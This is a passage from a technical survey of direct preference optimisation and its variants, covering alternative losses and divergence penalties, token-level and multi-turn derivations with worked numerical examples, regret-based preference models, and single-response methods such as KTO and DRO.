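- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss, (u − 1)².
- Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), which is zero once the preferred response leads by at least 1.

Papers often write the IPO loss as the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and 1/(2β). Apart from a constant factor, this is the same loss with β doubled.

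The normalising constant cancels in all three losses, but the same labels lead to different results under each. For a single pair where a share p of labellers prefer the first response, minimising each loss gives the following values of u.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 100% | no finite value | 1 | 1 or more |

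The logistic loss recovers the Bradley–Terry reward difference. The squared loss gives 2p − 1, so over many pairs its reward measures how often a response beats others in the dataset. For a single pair, the hinge loss records only which response the majority prefers. The last row explains much of the interest in IPO, because under DPO a pair with unanimous labels pushes the two log-ratios apart without limit. *Cal-DPO* (2024) adds that IPO and SLiC do not require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is another reason to consider them. They still give each response a single number, so they cannot represent circular preferences either.

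In practice, the choice of loss has mattered less than one might expect from this table. Tang and colleagues compared several losses in a controlled setting and on summarisation. Once they had tuned β for each loss, they found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference policy. The best β differed considerably between losses, so comparing them at the same β would be misleading.

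The original version of SLiC, as *3D-Properties* (2024) writes it, differs from the one in the list in two ways. The hinge applies to the raw log-probabilities, with no reference policy, and the loss has a second term, −η·log π_θ(y_w|x), which encourages the model to imitate the preferred response. The hinge still depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities. The imitation term involves only one response, so it would contain log Z(x) if we rewrote it in terms of rewards. This doesn't make the loss harder to compute, because a language model's probabilities already add to one and the program never converts them into rewards.

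### Other penalties for leaving the reference policy

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with f(1) = 0.

(This f is the function that defines the penalty, not the loss.) Choosing f(t) = t·log t gives the KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, asked which other members of the family allow a loss like DPO's. The optimal policy has to satisfy two constraints, that its probabilities add to one and that none is negative. With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

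r(x,y) = β·f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ(x) − α(y).

The multiplier τ(x) enforces the constraint that the policy's probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in any reward difference. For the KL penalty used in DPO, f′(t) = log t + 1, so the multiplier that cancels is τ(x) = β·log Z(x) − β, where Z(x) is the partition function. Solving for the policy under this penalty puts τ(x) inside an exponential, where subtracting a number is the same as dividing by its exponential. Other penalties also have a τ(x), but it generally doesn't correspond to a single number that divides every probability.

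The other multiplier, α(y), keeps the probability of response y from going below zero. Each response has its own α(y), so it does not cancel. It is zero whenever π*(y|x) is positive, so the cancellation is complete only if the optimal policy gives every response positive probability.

The chi-squared penalty, f(t) = (t − 1)², can violate this. For this penalty, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the optimal policy as

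π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·max(0, 1 + (r(x,y) − τ(x))/(2β)).

In the three-response example with β = 1, τ is 1.1 and all three probabilities are positive, so the formula without α gives the correct reward differences. With β = 0.25, τ is 1.25 and the optimal policy chooses A a quarter of the time, B three quarters of the time, and C never. The formula still gives the correct difference of 1 between B and A, but it gives 1.25 instead of 2 between B and C. The missing 0.75 is α(C). The policy would be the same if C's reward were −100, so we cannot tell from the policy how low C's reward is.

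The optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability if f′(t) falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero, because raising a response's probability from zero then reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate. Wang and colleagues list the forward KL divergence (which swaps the two policies), the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 as penalties that meet this condition. Chi-squared and total variation do not. The choice of penalty also affects how the trained model behaves. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on an Anthropic dialogue dataset, the usual KL penalty gave the highest accuracy (67%) and the least varied output, while forward KL gave the lowest accuracy (54%) and the most varied output. Jensen–Shannon came close to the usual penalty on both measures.

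Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared penalty for a different reason. Under the KL penalty, an error in the learned reward can have a large effect, because the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β, rather than linearly as under chi-squared. They add the two penalties so that the constant cancels. Their method, χPO, replaces log ρ in the DPO loss with ρ + log ρ and caps the resulting difference between the two responses. The KL part can have any positive weight, because they use it in the proof only to keep every probability above zero. They prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the dataset covers the policy one hopes to match, whereas the known guarantees for DPO depend on how well it covers every policy under consideration.

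*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the condition on f′ is also necessary when f is smooth and f′ has a limit at zero, and that f does not have to be convex. As with the KL penalty, r − β·f′(ρ) is the same for all responses at any optimum where every response has positive probability, whether or not f is convex. The paper's method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives f′(t) = (log t)/t. The drawback of this nonconvex f is that f′ rises and then falls. It has the same value at t = 2 and t = 4, so a response whose probability has doubled gets the same implicit reward as one whose probability has quadrupled.

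They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to summarise Reddit posts and had a GPT-4 model judge the results against the starting model. After one pass through the data, DPO, χPO and SquaredPO each won between 50.8% and 51.8% of comparisons. After four passes, DPO had dropped to 34.7% and χPO to 48.3%, while SquaredPO was at 51.0%. SquaredPO avoided the damage from overtraining, but no method improved much on the starting model. All the runs used a β of 0.01, a standard setting for DPO that they did not tune for SquaredPO.

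### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even outperformed a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same objective, so this suggests that PPO optimised it less well.

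For the second task, the researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 tended to prefer longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used a prompt that also asked for conciseness. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

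The third task was single-turn dialogue, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to those people had chosen in the dataset. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This task provides weaker evidence about PPO, because the one available PPO model was no better than its base model, and the researchers used best-of-128 sampling in its place.

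The experiments showed that a simple loss could match a complicated pipeline on small models. They could not settle which method is better in general, because that depends on how well someone tunes PPO and on the data available to each method.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Lambert writes that developers took until autumn 2023 to find data and settings with which DPO worked well. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular, and it is still a common stage in training open models. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, were trained with DPO on reasoning traces after supervised training. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 with DPO and a loss for classifying single responses as good or bad. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalised version of DPO before a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

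Most of the comparisons now come from AI models instead of people. Olmo 3's developers went further and relied on a difference in quality between two models, for example by treating a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred to one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Training on a fixed dataset limits what the policy can learn, and laboratories with enough engineers can get better performance from methods that sample new responses during training.

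DPO is also used for image generation, where the cancellation solves only part of the problem. The loss still contains the probabilities of the two images being compared, and many image generators cannot compute the probability of an image they produce. For diffusion models, which need many steps to make an image, earlier methods substitute a lower bound on the likelihood or use the probabilities of individual steps, but newer generators that need only a few steps often provide neither.

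Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, estimate the missing probabilities from samples. For each prompt, they draw images from the trained generator and the reference generator, and measure how close these are to the preferred and rejected images in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder. A preferred or rejected image with many close neighbours among a generator's samples counts as probable under that generator. Training with these estimates in the DPO loss pulls the generator towards preferred images and away from rejected ones. In a one-dimensional test where they knew the correct answer, four types of generator all came within a KL divergence of about 0.003 of it. On two fast versions of the image model SDXL, the method had higher win rates and human ratings than two other preference-learning methods, and it also worked on a generator of protein structures. The team prove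 that their loss approaches the DPO loss as the number of samples grows, but with a finite number every likelihood in it is approximate.

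## The identity over sequences of tokens and actions

The derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, but a language model writes one token at a time, and algorithms such as PPO train it token by token. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two by rederiving the DPO loss with each token as a separate action. Each position in the response then has its own normalising constant, but summing the token rewards cancels all of these constants except the one at the prompt.

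### The telescoping sum

Here s_t is the prompt plus the first t tokens of the response, and a_t is the next token. Each token earns a reward r(s_t, a_t). In ordinary RLHF this reward is zero until the last token, which earns the score for the complete response, but the derivation allows any token rewards. With no discounting and a KL penalty at every token, the equations of maximum causal entropy become

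Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β·log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

The sum inside V(s) is a partition function for the next token alone.

Taking the logarithm of the third equation and substituting the first gives

r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s) = β·log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)].

This is the step that IQ-Learn uses to recover a reward from a Q-function. If we write this equation for each token and add up the results over a response of T tokens, each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After the last token there is nothing left to earn, so V(s_T) = 0, and

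Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = Σ_t β·log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V(s_0).

The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so this is the policy-to-reward identity, with V(s_0) = β·log Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt have the same V(s_0), even if their lengths differ, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and leaves the usual DPO loss.

The loss is the same as before, but the derivation gives each token's log-ratio a meaning. It also connects Q-values with a model's logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities. If Q includes the term β·log π_ref, the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-values for some reward, up to the factor β. As in potential-based shaping, adding the same number to every logit at one position changes these Q-values and the rewards recovered from them, but not the policy.

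### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either a or b, and the reference policy chooses between them with equal probability. Let β = 1. Only the complete response earns a reward: 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for ba or bb.

We work backwards from the end. After a, the soft value is log(½e² + ½e⁰) = 1.434. After b, both continuations have reward 1, so the soft value is 1. At the start, it is log(½e^1.434 + ½e¹) = 1.240. Summing over the four complete responses gives Z = 3.456, whose logarithm is also 1.240.

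| Response | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| ab | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| ba | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| bb | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

Each sum equals the reward minus 1.240. The sums for aa and ba differ by 0.760 + 0.240 = 1, which matches the difference in their rewards.

The first token earns no reward itself, but choosing a raises the soft value from 1.240 to 1.434, so a has a log-ratio of 0.194. Its log-ratio is positive even in ab, the worst response, where only the second token has a negative log-ratio. A token's log-ratio times β is its advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the difference between the token's Q-value and the soft value of the position where the model chose it.

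The advantages don't show which tokens earned the original reward. Suppose the first token a earned 1 immediately, and the second token then earned 1 in aa and −1 in ab. The totals and every number in the last three columns would stay the same. Comparisons between complete responses depend only on the totals, so they can't distinguish these two rewards either, but they do determine the optimal policy and therefore the advantages.

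Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In their main example, the writer of a post asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The tokens with these errors had low implicit rewards, while the rewards of the other tokens changed little. This early, qualitative result was based on a few examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the model finds errors.

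The same team also tested beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The telescoping sum implies that searching for probable text under π* favours a high total of the reward so far, the soft value at the current position, and β·log π_ref summed over the tokens. In the 2024 experiments, keeping five candidates raised the model's win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10 to 15 points, as judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers saw as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward.

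Later methods tried to supply more detailed credit directly. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and used the scores to weight the token log-ratios. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, this raised the win rate from 29.4% with DPO to 30.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 25.9% to 27.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The margins of error were about 2 points.

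Weighting a log-ratio amounts to changing β for that token. The soft values still telescope if β varies between positions, provided that all possible next tokens at a position share the same β. Scores for finished sentences can give different weights to the first tokens of two responses to the same prompt, so the original cancellation argument does not cover this case. *TGDPO* (2025) instead introduces token-level rewards by replacing the sequence problem with a series of token problems whose combined maximum is an upper bound on the maximum of the original problem. An upper bound alone doesn't guarantee that the two problems have the same optimal policy.

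### What the telescoping requires

The cancellation requires a common start, an end state with value zero, no discounting and deterministic transitions. The two-token example shows what happens when each of the first three conditions fails.

If two sequences have different starts, the difference between their starting values remains. Suppose we compare only the second tokens of aa and ba. Their rewards are 2 and 1, a difference of 1, but their log-ratios are 0.566 and 0, a difference of 0.566. The remaining 0.434 is the difference between the soft values after a and after b.

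If a response stops before the end, its final soft value remains in the sum. The first tokens a and b have both earned zero reward so far, so a labeller who considers only the reward received would be indifferent between them. But their log-ratios differ by 0.434, so the predicted probability that the labeller chooses token a is 61%. Datasets that include responses cut off by a length limit can have this problem.

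With discounting, the soft values still telescope if the token at step t gets weight γ^t, but the sum in the DPO loss is unweighted. With γ = 0.5 in the example, the discounted rewards of aa and ba differ by 0.5, and so do the weighted sums of their log-ratios. The unweighted sums differ by 0.78, which matches neither the discounted reward difference nor the undiscounted reward difference of 1.

Transitions are deterministic while the model is writing, but they can become random once it calls a tool or waits for a user to reply.

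### Replies from tools and users

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what a random reply does to the sum. The model cannot know the reply when it acts, so its Q-value contains the expected soft value of the next state. The trajectory, however, continues from the state that actually occurred. For a task whose only reward u comes at the end,

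u = Σ_h β·log[π*(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h)] + V(s_1) + Σ_h [V(s_{h+1}) − E[V(s_{h+1})]],

where a_h is everything the model writes in turn h, and the last sum covers every reply. V(s_1) still cancels between two trajectories from the same prompt. The last sum, which measures how lucky the model was with the replies, generally doesn't.

Suppose a model can answer directly for a reward of 1, or call a tool that returns a result worth 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, after which the model has no more choices to make. Suppose also that β = 1 and that the reference policy chooses each option half of the time. Both options have an expected reward of 1, so the optimal policy also chooses each half of the time. A labeller who compares outcomes almost always prefers the tool trajectory when the result is worth 10, but only 27% of the time when it is worth 0, or 34% overall. Training with the DPO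 loss on these comparisons would therefore produce a policy that calls the tool 34% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the soft values after each reply. In the example, this bound is 12, and the term is either 9 or −1.

The term is zero in their own application, because they trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, and the code in the history determines the program's output. Their loss sums the log-ratios of the tokens the model wrote and masks the interpreter's output. The probabilities of that output would cancel anyway, because the interpreter behaves identically under the trained and reference policies. Some earlier work had treated tool output as if the model had written it.

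Training used preferences based on whether the final answer was correct, and new trajectories collected along the way. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH benchmark. A newer 9-billion-parameter Gemma gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH. These gains are relative to the supervised models, so they include the effects of both the new data and the multi-turn loss.

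When the replies come from a person or another language model, masking removes their tokens from the loss but does not remove the luck term. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate this term and adding the estimate as a margin to the predicted reward difference. In the tool example, the correct margin would be 9 after a success and −1 after a failure, and the fitted policy would again choose each option half the time. But a separate value network removes much of DPO's simplicity, and the researchers left this extension to future work.

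*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that the token advantages in one turn add up to the whole turn's advantage, because all the internal values cancel. Randomness between turns doesn't affect this cancellation, so an algorithm can assign credit to whole turns and treat the random replies separately.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) gives a practical reason to work with turns. Each transition within a response adds one token, but a transition between turns adds a block of text from outside. The paper argues that a value model trained on both kinds tends towards an average of the two, which makes its advantage estimates less accurate.

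### Trajectories of different lengths

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO does not carry over to multi-turn tasks because the partition function depends on the current state. The partition function does depend on the state at each step, but the state-dependent terms cancel over complete trajectories when the conditions above hold. The paper's setting has a discount factor below 1, so the plain DPO sum does not apply exactly.

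Their method, DMPO, replaces the penalty on the policy with a penalty on the occupancy measure d(s,a), the discounted share of steps on which an agent is in state s and takes action a. These shares add to one over all state–action pairs together, so there is a single partition function Z:

r(s,a) = β·log[d*(s,a)/d_ref(s,a)] + β·log Z.

This constant appears at every step, so its total depends on the length of the trajectory. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum contains β·log Z about 4.1 times after five steps and 6.5 times after ten. Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's total by this factor, (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), so that both trajectories contain the constant exactly once. The unknown transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of occupancy measures, and the final loss is a DPO loss in which step t, counting from zero, has weight

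γ^t·(1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γ^T).

For a five-step trajectory with γ = 0.9, the weights fall from 1 on the first step to 0.16 on the last.

Dividing by length also changes the assumption about human preferences. The Bradley–Terry model now compares average rewards instead of totals, so ten steps that earn 1 each tie with five steps that earn 1 each. The researchers also acknowledge that the optimal occupancy measure in the formula may not be one that a policy can produce, because each state contains the whole history, which restricts the possible measures. They describe the loss as a good approximation in general.

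They compared DMPO with DPO on simulated shopping, science and household tasks, using two 7-billion-parameter models and rejected trajectories that included repetitive or meaningless actions. DMPO had the higher average reward in eight of ten comparisons. Its largest gain over DPO was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its largest loss was 0.041. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the rejected trajectories became longer, while DMPO's was stable. Lower values of γ worked better with this noisy data, so part of the benefit probably comes from giving less weight to the late steps, where the rejected trajectories were least informative.

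### Preferences based on regret

All these derivations assume that people compare trajectories by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, give an example in which this seems wrong. An agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal. Two segments of its behaviour each last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2, but in one the agent heads straight for the goal and in the other it makes bad moves. Most people would prefer the first, whereas a model based on total reward predicts that they are equally likely to choose either.

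Under the regret model, which Knox's group introduced in 2022, people judge how far each decision fell short of the best available one. The regret of a decision is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the negative of its advantage. In the example, the direct segment has a regret of 0 and the other a regret of 4. The group found that the regret model fitted a dataset of human preferences better than the total-reward model did.

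Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, combined this model with soft optimality. With an entropy bonus of weight β and no reference policy, the advantage is exactly β·log π*(a|s). The probability of preferring one segment to another is then

σ( Σ_t γ^t·β·log π*(a_t|s_t) − Σ_t γ^t·β·log π*(a′_t|s′_t) ),

where the primes mark the second segment. No value term appears, so nothing has to cancel. The segments can start in different states, stop before the end of the task and include random transitions. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) fits a policy to this formula directly. DPO is the special case, once a reference policy is included, in which each segment is a single action from the same state.

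In the two-token example, a labeller who judges by regret prefers the first token a to b 61% of the time, as the log-ratios predict. For complete responses to the same prompt, the regret and total-reward models make identical predictions. Knox and colleagues prove this for segments that share a starting state, end in terminal states and have deterministic transitions. Ordinary DPO data therefore can't show which of the two models describes people better.

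The models differ in whether luck affects a person's preferences. In the tool example, someone who judges by regret is indifferent between the tool call and the direct answer, whatever the tool returns, and the plain loss then gives the correct policy. Labels from someone who judges by results produce the bias that Xiong and colleagues describe. Labels that come from checking final answers always depend on results, so the regret model cannot justify using the plain loss for them when replies are random.

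CPL also requires the labeller's discount factor. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the dataset. Hejna and colleagues reduce this second problem by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount then lowers the loss, so training favours actions in the data.

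The researchers tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, using segments of 64 steps. They compared it mainly with P-IQL, which learns a reward from preferences and then trains a policy on it. With one comparison per pair of segments and direct access to the simulator's state, CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With images as input, it performed about as well as P-IQL on most tasks and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. The preference labels came from a trained agent's regret, so these tests could not show whether people judge by regret. In smaller tests with human labels, CPL scored 109.1 against P-IQL's 88.6 on one dataset but 48.3 against 71.6 on another. The researchers suspect that the second dataset's labeller followed fixed rules that did not match the regret model.

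*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses a version of CPL with a reference policy, replacing log-probabilities with log-ratios. It combines this with labels that mark individual segments as safe or unsafe, so a robot can learn from both preferences and safety labels without separate reward and cost models.

### Accounting for who produced the behaviour

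The advantage measures a decision on the assumption that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that preference data often comes from agents that don't. If a poor agent makes a good move and then wastes it, CPL has to attribute the bad outcome to the move or to chance. They define regret as V*(s) − Q^π(s,a) instead, where π is the policy that produced the segment. They prove that

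Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = β·(expected discounted sum of KL(π ‖ π*) over the later states),

so the negative regret is β·log π*(a|s) minus this sum.

Suppose the uniform reference policy produced the responses in the two-token example. After the first token a, it earns 2 or 0 with equal probability, so Q^π is 1. The optimal policy achieves 1.434, and the difference of 0.434 is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions after a. After b, both policies achieve 1. By this definition, a and b have the same regret, 0.240, because the uniform policy earns 1 on average after either token. CPL would still predict that people prefer a.

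Like CPL, the resulting method, PPL, raises the probability of actions in preferred segments. It also moves the learned policy towards the policies that produced those segments and away from the policies that produced the rejected ones. PPL approximates the KL terms from the next few steps of the recorded segment to avoid simulating every possible future. With no look-ahead, it reduces to CPL.

On the same six MetaWorld tasks, with four datasets per task, PPL had a higher success rate than CPL in 22 of 24 comparisons and a higher rate than P-IQL in 14 of 24. On one bin-picking dataset, the success rate was 83.5% for PPL and 22.7% for CPL. The labels may have been noisier than in the original CPL experiments, which could explain some of CPL's poor results.

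PPL needs to know which policy produced each segment. When the policy is unknown, Cho and colleagues treat the recorded actions as the choices of a deterministic policy. This worked almost as well as knowing the policy when all the data came from agents of similar skill, but performance fell substantially when the data mixed agents with success rates of 20% and 50%. The regret model also assumes that the labeller takes the agent's skill into account, which may be hard to judge from a short clip.

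### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but a developer fits a standard reward model to their choices, the model learns an approximation of the advantage function. The developer then trains a policy to maximise the sum of these advantages as if they were rewards. Knox and colleagues asked how much harm this does, using ordinary advantages without an entropy bonus or KL penalty.

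Using exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so the highest possible total from any state is zero, and an agent achieves it by always taking the best action, whatever the discount factor. Learning can also be faster, because the immediate reward already reflects the long-term consequences of each action. The advantage function is the true reward after shaping with the optimal value function as the potential. In the experiments, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true reward. But this extra training is unnecessary, since the agent could choose the action with the highest advantage in each state.

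Errors in the learned advantages can change the optimal policy. If every comparison involves segments of equal length, adding 0.1 to the advantage of every action changes both totals equally, so the shift is undetectable from the data. But an agent that treats the shifted advantages as rewards earns 0.1 for each optimal action, so it can accumulate reward indefinitely by never finishing the task. A shift of −0.1 favours finishing early, even when the task is to keep going.

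Knox's team tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds, using the highest total reward on any loop to predict whether an agent would avoid or seek the end of the task. In 1,005 of 1,080 runs, treating the learned advantages as rewards performed the same as acting on them directly. In 73 of the other 75, the difference went in the predicted direction. Adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each further step, moved the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

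Hejna and colleagues point out that CPL avoids the undetected shift because its advantages are log-probabilities, and normalisation fixes their level. The same is true of DPO's implicit reward.

The distinction also affects how to interpret reward models in conversations. Developers of early chat assistants commonly trained the model to maximise the score of its next reply, ignoring later turns. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to zero, and Knox and colleagues found no justification for that choice. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect of a reply on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. The computation is the same under both interpretations, but adding up scores over several turns measures total reward only if the score is a reward.

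## Learning when the constant does not cancel

Much of the feedback on language models does not come in pairs. A user gives one answer a thumbs-up, or a program checks one solution to a mathematics problem and returns 1 or 0. This data is cheaper than comparisons, because users produce it while using a product and nobody has to generate a second response. But a single response leaves nothing to subtract, so a developer has to fit the whole identity,

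r(x,y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + V(x),

including the soft value V(x) = β·log Z(x). The obvious approach is least squares. Richemond and colleagues do this in Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which minimises

L(π, V) = ½·E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²],

where the average runs over recorded prompts, responses and scores.

In the three-response example, with β = 1 and responses drawn from the reference policy, setting V to zero requires log-ratios of 1, 2 and 0. No policy has these, because its probabilities would add to 3.776. The best-fitting policy picks A 46% of the time, B 43% and C 11%. It picks A more often than B, although B has the higher reward and the optimal policy picks it 59% of the time. Without V, the fit also depends on the level of the rewards. Adding 5 to every reward does not affect the optimal policy, but it moves the fit to 49%, 34% and 17%, close to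 the reference policy.

### One constant for every prompt

The simplest remedy is to use the same constant for all prompts. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024) learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Its loss is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO raises the implicit reward of good responses relative to this reference point and lowers that of bad ones. The reference point is an estimate of the KL divergence over the whole batch, so KTO needs neither pairs nor a second network. Richemond and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming the same partition function for every prompt in the batch.

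That assumption fails when some prompts have better responses available than others. The earlier pair of prompts, with rewards of (1, 2, 0) and (6, 7, 5), have true constants of 1.329 and 6.329. If we use their average, 3.829, in the squared loss for both prompts, the fitted policy picks B 96% of the time on the first prompt and 38% on the second, when the correct figure is 59% on both. KTO's loss has a different shape, so its numbers would differ, but fitting with any shared constant wrongly attributes an easy prompt's high rewards to the quality of the response.

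### Learning the constant with a network

DRO trains a second network to predict V(x) from the prompt. The policy and the value network can learn without any constraint tying them together, because the loss has only one solution. Richemond and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the policy that produced the data, μ, can give exactly the same set of responses as π_ref.

The optimal policy and its soft value make every squared term zero, so they minimise the loss. Any pair with zero loss must satisfy the identity for every response. The policy's probabilities then add to one only if V(x) = β·log Z(x), which makes the policy π*.

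The condition on the data is necessary. If C never appears in the data for the three-response example, any V above 1.274 fits the scores of A and B perfectly, and C receives the remaining probability. With V = 1.5, C receives 20% instead of the correct 5%.

In practice, the value network makes mistakes. Let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss for a fixed, imperfect V, and let V^π(x) = E_μ[r − β·log(π/π_ref)] be the best constant for a policy π. Richemond's team prove that

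|log[π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x)]| ≤ (2/β)·max_y |(V^{π_V}(x) − V(x))·(1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|.

With V = 0 in the example, the bound is 1.07. The largest actual error is 0.71, for C, which is twice as likely as it should be. The second factor on the right is zero if the data come from the fitted policy, so an error in V matters only when the data come from another source.

The gradient explains this. Each training step moves the policy in the direction

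E_μ[(r − V − β·log(π/π_ref))·∇log π].

In ordinary policy-gradient methods, the baseline only reduces noise, because the responses are sampled from π and the average of ∇log π over such responses is zero. This follows from the probabilities always adding to one. When the responses come from another policy μ, that average is generally not zero. If V is then too low, training pushes up the probability of every recorded response, so the policy imitates the dataset, as it did when we added 5 to the rewards. If V is too high, training pushes all of these probabilities down.

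Richemond's team compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. The larger model won 81.5% of comparisons against the starting model when trained with DRO and 78.2% when trained with KTO.

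The comparison was not entirely even. DRO trained on the numerical scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above the batch average. The researchers tried three values of β for KTO and the largest worked best, so an even larger value might have worked better.

Tests of DRO's design support using a separate constant for each prompt. In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, but only 72.1% with a single value for each batch. Using one network for both the policy and the value reduced the win rate to 55.5%. The full method therefore trains two networks, which makes it less simple than DPO.

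### Subtracting two scored responses

If a developer has scores for two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels again. REBEL, which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues published in 2024, fits the difference:

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β·log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β·log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])².

For B and A in the example, the two log-ratios should differ by exactly 1. DPO would use only which response won, so estimating the size of the gap would take many labels. Replacing the reward difference with a fixed target for the preferred response turns REBEL into IPO's squared loss.

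The constant causes no error in REBEL, but REBEL requires two scored responses to each prompt, so it cannot use logged data with only one rated response per prompt. Subtracting the scores also discards their absolute level. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes the case where both responses are better than what the model usually writes. A loss on the difference can still lower the probability of the weaker response, although the model would improve by producing either one.

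### Estimating the constant from samples

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so one could draw n responses, score them and compute

Ẑ(x) = (1/n)·Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β).

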